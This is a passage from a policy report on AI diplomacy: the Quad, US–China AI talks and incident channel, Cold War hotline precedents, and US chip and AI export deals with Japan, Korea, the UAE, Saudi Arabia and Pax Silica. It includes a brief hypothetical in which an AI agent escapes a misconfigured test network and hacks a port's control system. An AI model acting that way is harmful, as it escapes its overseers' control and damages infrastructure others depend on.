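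AI-ENGAGE does useful work, but it is not much of a substitute for a wider forum, because the OECD, the G7 and the UN's new AI bodies were not set up to fund research on subjects such as apple orchards. The Accelerator is a better candidate, since the UN could also help poorer countries to use AI, but it will count as a substitute only once the Quad has paid for something. The Quad also missed a chance to bring India into joint model testing with the other three members. That would have filled a gap, because the Network to which those three belong had tested models in Indian languages without India.

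There is no evidence so far that the Quad has undercut a wider forum, for example by trying to act as a bloc on AI in standards bodies. But its tone has become more exclusive. In 2021 and 2023 the four governments invited every country to adopt their principles. *Trump pushes AI with Quad leaders amid China rivalry* (2026) reported that Trump said in Manila that he wanted AI to be "dominated by nations that share our values and our common interests". The Quad would be undercutting a wider forum if it required recipients of the Accelerator's money to stay out of a UN programme or reject a shared standard, but it has published no such condition.

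## US–China talks on AI

The United States and China lack the trust that mostly exists between the governments in the agreements described so far. They talk about AI largely to stop an accident or a misunderstanding from becoming a conflict. Their officials met once on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years. In 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI at three summits. Around the time of the second, in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

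### The first round, 2023–2024

US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to open talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Their envoys met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* (Keaten, 2024) called the meeting an opening exchange of views. The agenda covered AI's technological risks, global governance and any other issue that concerned either side, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

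Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, reported that the two sides would also discuss how they define "risk" and "safety". A month earlier, American and European experts had left "risk" out of their shared list of terms. A US official told reporters not to expect a joint statement from the Geneva talks, and none followed. In separate accounts, the Americans said they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, so export controls were a source of friction from the first meeting.

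The two governments worked together more easily at the UN. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, an American text on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, with more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. On 1 July it adopted resolution 78/311, a Chinese text on helping developing countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. Both were adopted without a vote. Neither is binding or covers military uses of AI, so each government gave up little by backing the other's resolution. Still, other countries did not have to choose between the two texts.

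Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both governments included the point in their published accounts. The statement covers only the decision to use a weapon, so AI could still sort radar data or recommend targets to the person who decides. It also gives neither side a way to verify the other's compliance.

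China's agreement was new; the United States, Britain and France had already made a similar declaration in 2022. It was also a change from two months earlier, when China did not join about 60 governments in endorsing a non-binding blueprint on military AI at a conference in Seoul.

The newsletter article *China, US launch AI dialogue* presents the nuclear statement as a result of the Geneva meeting. The statement did follow the meeting, but the two presidents' advisers were also meeting on other matters, so it is hard to know how much the single day in Geneva contributed. The two governments later agreed to arrange a second round of the dialogue (Geopolitechs, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*), but it had not taken place by May 2026. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) cite the stalled Geneva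 meeting in arguing that each delegation should pair senior officials with technical experts.

### From Beijing to Washington in 2026

Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, the first visit to China by a US president in nine years, according to Fudan University (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said during the summit that the two delegations were discussing guardrails for AI and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026). Bessent thought China was interested because the United States was ahead.

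China confirmed less than this. Its foreign ministry said on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, mentioned no protocol. The two countries had also called the Geneva talks an "intergovernmental dialogue", so the leaders were reviving an old commitment at least as much as making a new one.

Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that officials aimed to hold the talks before Xi's return visit to the United States. The talks took place before the visit, in New York on 20 September. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, represented the United States. The meeting was a round of trade negotiations, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related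 issues* (2026) gives the AI discussion one sentence at the end. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

In 2024 China's foreign ministry announced the talks and their agenda. By September 2026 its commerce ministry was reporting on them as part of tariff negotiations. One advantage of the new arrangement is that trade officials meet often and can add AI to their agenda. But trade disputes have already delayed Britain's technology deal with the United States and the Quad's summit, and a breakdown in tariff talks could now interrupt the US–China talks on AI as well.

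### The two texts of September 2026

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the 25th. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' passages on AI one after the other. Each passage is only three sentences long.

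| Point | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of SI | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
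| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The passages match so closely that officials must have worked from a common draft. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes intelligence sound "fake". The Chinese list of eight results does not include this agreement and uses "AI" throughout.

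If both governments treat "AI incident" and "SI incident" as synonyms, the difference is only in wording. But many researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people, and in that sense an "SI incident" would be much rarer than an "AI incident". The Quad dealt with the same problem in November by adding a footnote.

The next exchange is the only item in either passage with a date, which makes it the only substantive commitment. The word "next" suggests that both sides counted the New York talks as the first. An October meeting would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one, while one in mid-November would arguably have met both.

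The incident channel has no date, and the two passages leave out nearly everything else that officials would need in order to run it:

- **What counts as an incident.** Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which events would be serious enough. They might include a model that escapes from a test, a criminal's use of a model to attack a bank, or a failure in a military system.
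- **Who staffs it.** The governments named no ministry or agency on either side. A treasury official, an army officer and an engineer would each understand a different part of a warning.
- **What follows an alert.** The passages set no deadline for sending or answering one, no list of facts to include, and no duty to investigate or report back.

According to the Chinese text, the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum could become more useful than the AI channel in an emergency involving weapons, but the Chinese text does not connect the two.

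### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November, nine days before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerts, but did not say it was working. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

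Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC about an agreement on military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described it inconsistently. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

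The first of those versions could cover a drone's choice of route, while the last might cover only the order to begin an attack, leaving AI to choose the targets afterwards. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word the two governments used for nuclear weapons in 2024, because a commander who approves a machine's recommendation without reading it is still involved.

China's account doesn't confirm the military agreement. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent described, and broader, but Xinhua reported it as Xi's view of what the countries should do, not as something the leaders had agreed. Xinhua also did not mention military decisions.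 The 2024 nuclear statement is better evidence of a shared position because both governments published it.

The two leaders may have reached a wider understanding. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails", which it did not list, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Over a week after the summit, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

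The leaders discussed AI at their Shenzhen meeting, but it is unclear whether this counts as the dialogue's November session. IANS had interpreted the September wording as referring to that meeting. Neither Bessent's interview nor Xinhua's report mentions a separate session of officials, the exchange of testing practices that Bessent had expected, or any progress on the incident channel. As far as the public evidence shows, the two countries had still only agreed to create the channel.

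Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists two issues left for that meeting, neither of which concerns AI: the two countries' proposed tariff cuts and the future of their tariff truce.

### How a warning could reduce danger

A hypothetical case shows what the channel might do. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking ability on a network that its staff believe is sealed, but someone has misconfigured it. The agent reaches the internet and breaks into the control system of a Chinese container port, stopping the cranes.

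Chinese investigators trace the attack to American servers. They can tell that it was skilled and aimed at important infrastructure, but not that it resulted from a mistake. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre on international security in Beijing, warns that rival powers could easily misinterpret such an event as deliberate escalation. If Chinese officials make that error, they may retaliate against an American port, and the United States would then be responding to a deliberate attack.

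With a working channel, events could go differently:

1. The company discovers the fault, shuts the agent down and informs the US government.
2. An American official decides that the event is serious enough to report.
3. The official sends the time of the break-in, the internet addresses the agent used and confirmation that it has stopped.
4. A Chinese duty officer verifies that the message is genuine and passes it to the port's investigators and the military.
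5. The investigators compare the details with the port's records and watch for further activity.
6. Both governments hold back while they exchange what they find.

The message helps because a deliberate attacker would be less likely to send it. Suppose Chinese officials begin by thinking there is a 50% chance that the attack was deliberate. They also believe that the United States would send a warning in 80% of accidents but in only 20% of deliberate attacks, as a cover story. After a warning, the probability of a deliberate attack is

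0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%.

If Chinese officials thought an attacker would send a warning just as often as an honest government, they would learn nothing from the message and the estimate would stay at 50%. The technical details matter because an attacker can easily claim that an attack was an accident, but would give up an advantage by handing over addresses and methods that the victim can use to block the intrusion.

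Under the same assumptions, the probability of a deliberate attack rises to 80% if no warning comes, because officials who expected a warning treat silence as evidence. Without a channel, they would have learned nothing from silence. An agreed channel that nobody staffs could therefore be worse than no channel if the other side believes it works.

Each gap in the September texts could break this sequence. Without a definition, the American official may decide that a stopped crane does not qualify. Without named staff, the message may reach someone who does not know what to do with it. Without an agreed response, the Chinese side may take the details and say nothing, and the Americans may then regret having admitted fault. The first step is also a problem, because the US government can report only what the company tells it.

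The channel would help less if a criminal in a third country downloaded a model and used it to attack the port. Both governments might be unsure who was responsible. Each could deny involvement, but a government that had carried out the attack would also deny it.

### The Cold War precedents

Berkowitz reports that some commentators have likened the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was actually a teleprinter line. On 20 June 1963, the two governments agreed to set it up, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. The line opened ten weeks later.

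The Incidents at Sea agreement of 25 May 1972 dealt with American and Soviet warships shadowing each other closely and sometimes colliding. It set rules for their behaviour and gave the two navies a way to discuss violations.

| | 1963 hotline | 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement | 2026 AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to use it | "In time of emergency" | Before dangerous exercises, and after collisions or other incidents | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents" |
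| Who handles it | Operators at fixed terminals, who must deliver messages promptly to the head of government | Ships' commanders and naval attachés | Not stated |
| Rules of conduct | None | No simulated attacks on the other side's ships; three to five days' notice of dangerous activities | None |
| Review | None required | Annual meetings of naval officers | Not stated |

The US–Soviet hotline shows that a channel can work without a definition of "incident". Negotiators were vague about when leaders should use the line but exact about how it would operate, down to the cable route and the coding equipment. Leaders could then decide when a message was worth sending. The September 2026 texts are vague about both when a channel should be used and how it would operate. Naming the staff and the equipment would therefore be more urgent than defining "incident".

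Something close to the invented case of the port happened in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that American carrier aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the aircraft were entering the war.

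The 1972 agreement could be a model for a fuller arrangement on AI. It banned simulated attacks, and the United States and China might similarly promise not to test AI agents against each other's real infrastructure. Yearly meetings would let engineers discuss small failures before a large one occurred. The 1972 drafters could be specific because navies had decades of experience with close encounters and already shared international rules for avoiding collisions, but governments have much less experience with AI incidents.

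The comparison with ships also fails in other ways. A warship's flag tells an observer which government to call, but an AI agent may act through rented computers in several countries, and a private company or a criminal may have started it. Navies could order their captains to follow the 1972 rules, while the US government does not run the companies that build the country's most advanced models. Ships also take minutes or hours to close on each other, whereas software can copy itself or attack many targets before anyone has written a message.

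Equipment is not the main obstacle to communication between Washington and Beijing. The two militaries had a telephone link long before 2023, but in February of that year China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. A new channel could fail in the same way if Chinese leaders see answering a call as a concession.

### Useful steps or empty ones?

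The favourable view rests mostly on what the talks could lead to. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the Washington summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued its working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. Fudan University considered the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Tsinghua CISS was also hopeful, because the heads of AI laboratories in both countries had begun to speak more openly about risk, but it urged the two governments to move quickly.

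MacCarthy and Schonander favor modest talks in which the two countries exchange technical practices and negotiate nothing. The talks would cover only shared dangers, such as cyberattacks, misuse of AI for weapons, and unreliable systems, and would leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. By that standard, talks can succeed without producing a treaty, but they have to include some technical exchange, and there is no public sign that the 2026 meetings have done so.

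Less favourable accounts focus on the lack of results. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) described Xi's visit to Washington as more pomp than substance. It also contrasted Xi's emphasis on human control with Trump's repeated dismissal of the idea that AI could threaten humanity. If the president does not take the danger seriously, American officials may find it harder to get staff and money for the channel.

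The first round gives each camp some support. It produced no joint statement, but six months later the two countries reached a real, if narrow, agreement on nuclear weapons. The promised second round did not happen, and formal talks on AI risks stopped for two years. A single exchange of views may therefore be worth having, but this record gives little reason to expect one to lead to another without a deadline.

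Chip controls further complicate the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres from which Chinese companies can rent computing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the leaders met. Bessent said the H200, which he described as Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them.

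Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes two versions of the argument that export controls endanger the talks. After Anthropic published a policy memo favouring both stricter controls and deeper engagement on safety, Paul Triolo, a consultant, responded that publicly blaming Chinese progress on loopholes and illicit copying "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". Sebastian Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, wants Washington to consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact.

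The Shenzhen summit is evidence against the strongest version of this argument, because the new restrictions didn't stop Xi from meeting Trump or calling for more communication on AI safety. It is weaker evidence about technical cooperation, because outsiders would see little difference if China kept attending summits but withheld the test results and incident reports that would make the dialogue useful. Under Mallaby's proposal, China could check whether chips arrived, but the United States would have trouble checking whether China kept a promise about safety.

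Bessent said that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. But in the same interview he said that cyberattackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, and that America's lead was the best defence. If the United States treats each of these attacks as an AI incident, officials may use the channel mainly for complaints. Limiting the channel at first to accidents, where each side reports its own failures, would make that less likely.

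### Wider forums and the countries outside the room

The US and China referred to wider forums less in their 2026 AI talks than in 2024. Global governance was on the agenda in Geneva, and the White House's account of the Lima meeting mentioned that the two countries had co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions. Those resolutions are the best example of the two countries working in a wider forum, although nothing shows that the bilateral talks produced them. The AI passages of September 2026 do not mention the UN or any other forum. The 1972 naval agreement had a much stronger link to wider international rules, because it required commanders to follow the collision rules that applied to all countries' ships.

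The incident channel could *substitute for* a wider forum, but only once it works. UN members could create a broader version for AI, similar to the directory the UN has kept since 2024 of officials whom governments can contact about serious cyber incidents. The United States and China would probably still want a private channel, since neither would tell the whole UN about a failure in a sensitive system.

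The 2024 nuclear statement already comes closer to being a substitute for wider forums. The UN's scientific panel is not allowed to study military AI, and China had declined to endorse the text from Seoul. But China accepted at least one limit on military AI in talks with the United States alone. The understanding that Bessent described in 2026 would extend this to conventional weapons, but it cannot count as a substitute until China confirms it.

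There is no evidence that the talks undercut a wider forum. Both countries remain free to support a UN channel or a broader agreement on military AI, and exchanging views does not commit them to a joint position. The talks could undercut a wider forum if the two countries agreed on a definition of "incident" and then refused to consider any other at the UN. China's efforts to build its own Shanghai-based AI organisation suggest that it does not want to rely on talks with Washington alone.

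Other countries would benefit only indirectly, mainly through a lower risk of war between the two powers. If the runaway agent in the invented case had also disabled a port in Vietnam or worked through a data centre in Singapore, the September texts would not have required Washington or Beijing to tell the country affected. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* advises Washington to work with its allies on shared principles for military AI while it talks to Beijing. That would help governments the United States already consults, but a country close to neither power would still depend on one of them choosing to warn it.

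## American technology deals on chips, investment and AI exports

Since 2025 the United States has used bilateral and small-group agreements mainly to sell its AI abroad. Partners get access to American chips, models and data-centre projects. In return they invest in the United States, help keep American technology away from China and promise to regulate AI lightly. Britain signed the first Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025, and Japan and South Korea signed theirs in October. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have separate arrangements to buy chips, and about 25 governments have signed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on supply chains.

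A US executive order of July 2025 created an export programme that supports the same aim. Groups of American companies can propose packages for foreign customers that cover the complete AI "stack", from chips and data centres to models and applications. The government helps the packages it selects with diplomacy and financing, although the companies still need export licences. Each package must include measures to keep the models secure, but the order does not require anyone to test the models for dangerous abilities.

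In March 2026 the administration claimed a planned data centre in South Korea as a success for the programme, according to The Star's *US touts S. Korea data centre deal as win* (2026). Reflection AI, a New York start-up, and Shinsegae, a Korean retail group, had announced the 250-megawatt project, which would reportedly be the country's largest data centre but was then only a plan between the two companies.

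### Japan and South Korea

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Onoda Kimi, the Japanese science minister, signed their countries' deal in Tokyo on 28 October 2025. The *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2025) is non-binding, commits no money and has the same exit terms as the British deal. Unlike the British deal, it took effect when signed and has no link to trade talks.

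The two governments intend to promote exports of Japanese as well as American AI, and to ensure "rigorous enforcement of existing protection measures", which would include export controls. They also plan to compare their AI guidelines and harmonise them where they can. As in the British deal, they are "refocusing" the partnership between their testing institutes, this time towards promoting innovation through "a secure and trustworthy AI ecosystem". The institutes are to work on measurement and on understanding advanced models, but the text sets no dates and includes no joint test, and an outsider could not tell whether either government had kept any of its promises on AI.

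The memorandum also leaves out the G7, the OECD and the UN. The G7's absence is surprising, because Japan launched the group's Hiroshima Process, and a plan to harmonise AI guidelines would have been an obvious place to mention it.

Kratsios signed the South Korean deal in Gyeongju a day later. Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* describes it as non-binding and lists "safety standards" among the deal's plans, a phrase that does not appear in the text of the Japanese deal. The two countries may also work together to sell AI "across Asia and beyond", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *AI Exports Included in Agreements with Japan and Korea*.

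South Korea's deal goes further into domestic regulation. In its summary, *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025), the White House said the US would work with Korean officials to reduce burdens on technology companies and app platforms, especially by "removing barriers to innovative data hosting architectures". This presumably means changing rules on where and how companies store data. The summary does not specify a rule, so South Korea could meet this commitment with a small change or a large one.

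South Korea and the United States have followed up on the deal, though slowly. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea and U.S. to Jointly Foster AI, Quantum, Space, and Bio* (2025) reported plans for a joint committee to meet in Washington in 2026 and settle the details. In February 2026 the two governments agreed to launch a working group to carry out the deal, according to MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal* (2026).

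The large sums are in documents separate from the technology memoranda, which contain nothing quantifiable. On the day of the Tokyo signing, the White House announced projects under an existing Japanese commitment to invest $550 billion in the United States, in *President Donald J. Trump Drives Forward Billions in Investments from Japan* (2025). The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025) sets out South Korea's package of $150 billion for shipbuilding and another $200 billion of investment, alongside a 15% tariff on most Korean goods. The Japanese memorandum does not make cooperation on AI depend on the money, but Japan and South Korea both negotiated over technology, tariffs and investment in the same months with the same administration.

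### How the bargain works in the UAE

The UAE has money, land and energy but does not make advanced AI chips. American companies design the best ones, and the US government decides which countries may buy them. In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf, the two governments announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and a US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, whose full text they did not publish. The first large project on the site is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt computing cluster that the Abu Dhabi-backed company G42 is developing with Nvidia and other American firms.

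According to the US government's announcement, the UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. This commitment is substantive because anyone with figures for both could check it. The UAE also promised to bring its national-security rules closer to American ones and to stop others from diverting the chips. It has separately pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), a Russian trade site's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

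Diversion could mean shipping chips on to China or renting computing power in Abu Dhabi to a Chinese company. Inspectors who count chips would catch only the shipping, so the data centre also has to check who its customers are. G42 had already agreed to stop working with China under an earlier arrangement that gave it access to American technology, ServerNews reports, but fears of indirect Chinese access persisted.

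The United States can enforce this bargain more easily than most non-binding agreements because American exporters need licences under US law. If G42 broke its security promises, the Commerce Department could refuse the next licence without going to a court or arbitrator. The UAE has no equivalent control over chip supplies, although it could delay its investments.

In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi government-backed AI company (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). The department made the approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements, which it did not detail in its announcement.

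The United States relaxed its export controls on the UAE in July 2026, after the country had helped it in a military campaign in the Middle East. The Commerce Department moved the UAE from an export group that included China and Yemen to one with European countries, South Korea and India. According to ServerNews, G42 can now buy freely from American chipmakers for at least nine months, or until about April 2027. The time limit gives Washington a date on which to reconsider. Microsoft and OpenAI no longer need special licences, which used to take months, for their data centres in the UAE.

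*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that by early December builders had completed two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts. That capacity is a fifth of the Stargate cluster and 4% of the planned campus.

A Saudi plan gives a rough idea of how many chips those buildings could hold. Humain expects to install about 27,000 Nvidia chips in up to 84 megawatts of capacity, or about 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the 35,000 chips licensed to G42 would need about 109 megawatts, a little over half of the first phase. The estimate is crude because Humain and G42 may use different types of chip, but it suggests that filling even the first two buildings would take more chips than the November 2025 licence allowed.

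### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia signed its own AI memorandum with the United States in November 2025. The White House said the agreement would give the kingdom access to leading American systems while protecting US technology from foreign influence. Humain received permission to buy the same number of chips as G42. Hours earlier, it had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so the licence covered about 6% of the planned purchase.

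The Saudi company Humain's 27,000-chip project, announced in October 2026, is due to start by the end of the year, with large-scale installation from mid-2027. Hancock reports that the US eased export rules for the UAE in July but mentions no similar change for Saudi Arabia, which therefore appears to have made less progress than the UAE on both licences and construction.

Both Gulf arrangements depend heavily on decisions in Washington. Members of Congress renewed their push for stricter chip controls in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job over a scandal involving a suspected Chinese spy. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but pay more attention to compliance and to checks on who uses the chips.

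### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to reduce dependence on China for the minerals, chips and other goods that AI requires. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed at the launch. Qatar, the UAE and India joined early in 2026. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the EU signed on 25 June.

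Counts of Pax Silica's members differ slightly. ITIF gives 25 signatories in August 2026, while Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The counts may differ because of whether Taiwan is treated as a signatory. By either count, the group grew from a minilateral group of seven to a plurilateral one within eight months.

The signatories use the verbs "encourage", "seek" and "intend", and set no deadlines, budgets or quantities. They come closest to a promise when they say they "will endeavor" to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology, but they do not define a trusted partner.

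Two versions of the declaration are in circulation, and they differ on China. In the version printed in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, the signatories want to build "only trusted information networks", free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) and the Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration* share a milder wording, which omits both "only" and the countries of concern. A member that installed Huawei equipment would be acting against the harsher version, but under the milder one it could argue that it trusted Huawei.

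At the second Pax Silica summit in June 2026, 35 governments signed a separate statement on AI, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit* (2026). The signatories "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment", support both open and closed models, and may export AI together. The statement does not cover testing models or what to do if one causes harm.

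The United States had obtained firmer wording in its February 2026 bilateral statement with India. In it, both sides "pledge to adopt and mainstream" rules that advance innovation, according to a post by Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, quoted by Asianet Newsable. The 35 governments only "support the adoption" of such policies.

### The deals side by side

| Deal | Legal form | Firmest promise | Condition | Safety or testing | Wider forum on AI |
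|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (October 2025) | Non-binding memorandum | Redirect the institutes' partnership; no date or number | None | Measurement and understanding of advanced models | None |
| South Korea (October 2025) | Non-binding memorandum | Ease rules on data hosting and platforms | None in the US summary | "Safety standards" and measurement | None in the US summary |
| UAE (May 2025) | Announced framework, plus US export rules | Match data centres in the UAE with equally large ones in the US | Security and reporting terms for chips | Protection against diversion | None announced |
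| Saudi Arabia (November 2025) | Memorandum, plus US export licences | Access to American systems; licence for 35,000 chips | Security and reporting terms for chips | Protection of US technology | None announced |
| Pax Silica declaration (December 2025) | Non-binding declaration | Try to give "trusted partners" access to technology | None | "Trustworthy systems", undefined | None |
| AI Opportunity statement (June 2026) | Non-binding statement | Support "pro-growth" regulation | None | "Secure and trusted" AI, undefined | None |

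Throughout these deals, "secure" and "security" usually refer to controlling who can obtain the technology. A chip protected from smugglers can still run a model that helps someone attack a bank. The deals barely address dangers of this kind, which the American and British institutes were looking for when they tested Claude and o1 in 2024.

### The American objection to global governance

Vice-President JD Vance set out an early version of the American position at the Paris summit in February 2025. Dawn's *UK, US refuse to sign AI declaration* reported that he said "pro-growth AI policies" should take priority over safety. He still called for international rules that "foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it", according to eWeek.

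Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI, and that it preferred cooperation between sovereign nations to management by bureaucracies. At the Delhi summit five months later, he repeated that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

The United States has also acted on this view. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against.

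The administration still accepts some global texts. That same month it signed the non-binding Delhi declaration alongside China, Iran and Russia, as MeriTalk reported. One of the declaration's seven pillars is "secure and trusted AI". The administration therefore seems to object more to permanent international bodies than to common statements. Neither of the UN's present AI bodies can regulate anything, so the American argument against centralised control makes more sense as a warning about what such bodies might become.

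### A replacement for global governance, or a sales campaign?

Some American officials see the deals as a form of governance. When Reflection AI and Shinsegae announced their data centre, Helberg wrote that the countries that "will define the future of AI governance" are those "building the infrastructure now", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US touts S. Korea data centre deal as win* (2026). On this view, a country that buys American chips and models also tends to adopt the technical standards that come with them. The Japanese memorandum supports this reading, since it lists "related standards" among what the two countries want to export.

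Still, most of the deals' provisions promote exports, attract investment or limit China's access to technology, which the UN's two AI bodies were never meant to do. Washington would have the same reasons to sell chips to Abu Dhabi if the UN closed both bodies. The June 2026 statement is the most likely attempt to replace them, because it gives 35 governments a common position on how to regulate AI. But its support for "pro-growth" policies is too vague to guide regulators.

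The administration justifies the deals by pointing to China. Central Chronicle's *US says ‘Pax Silica’ declaration rejects weaponised dependency* reported that Helberg presented Pax Silica as a refusal of "weaponised dependency", in which a country uses its control of a vital supply as a threat. Officials also argue that private companies can provide partners with infrastructure faster than an international organisation could. Some evidence suggests that a buyer the United States turned away would look elsewhere. According to ServerNews, Huawei tried to sell Chinese AI chips to the UAE while the UAE was waiting for American approval.

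Critics reply that the deals can replace one dependence with another. The Korean data centre's developers promised "fully sovereign" AI on Korean soil, but the centre will run on Nvidia servers and an American company is helping to build it. South Korea would control the building and could apply its own privacy laws there, but it could not replace the chips if Washington stopped exports. Even close allies have reason to worry about this. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from Britain's testers.

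Most countries have no way to avoid dependence altogether. Buying from both powers might give them more bargaining strength, but the security terms make this difficult. A contract that guaranteed spare parts or let the customer keep running its models after a dispute would help more than a general promise of trust, but none of the published texts offers such a contract.

Pax Silica excludes Canada and Mexico, although Canada attended the first summit as a guest. Bean lists this among the common complaints about the group, along with complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some commentators have called it a "club" whose members could control chokepoints in the chip supply chain, and notes that the State Department has always described it as mainly about AI. Critics in China see it as a bloc for keeping others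 out of advanced technology.

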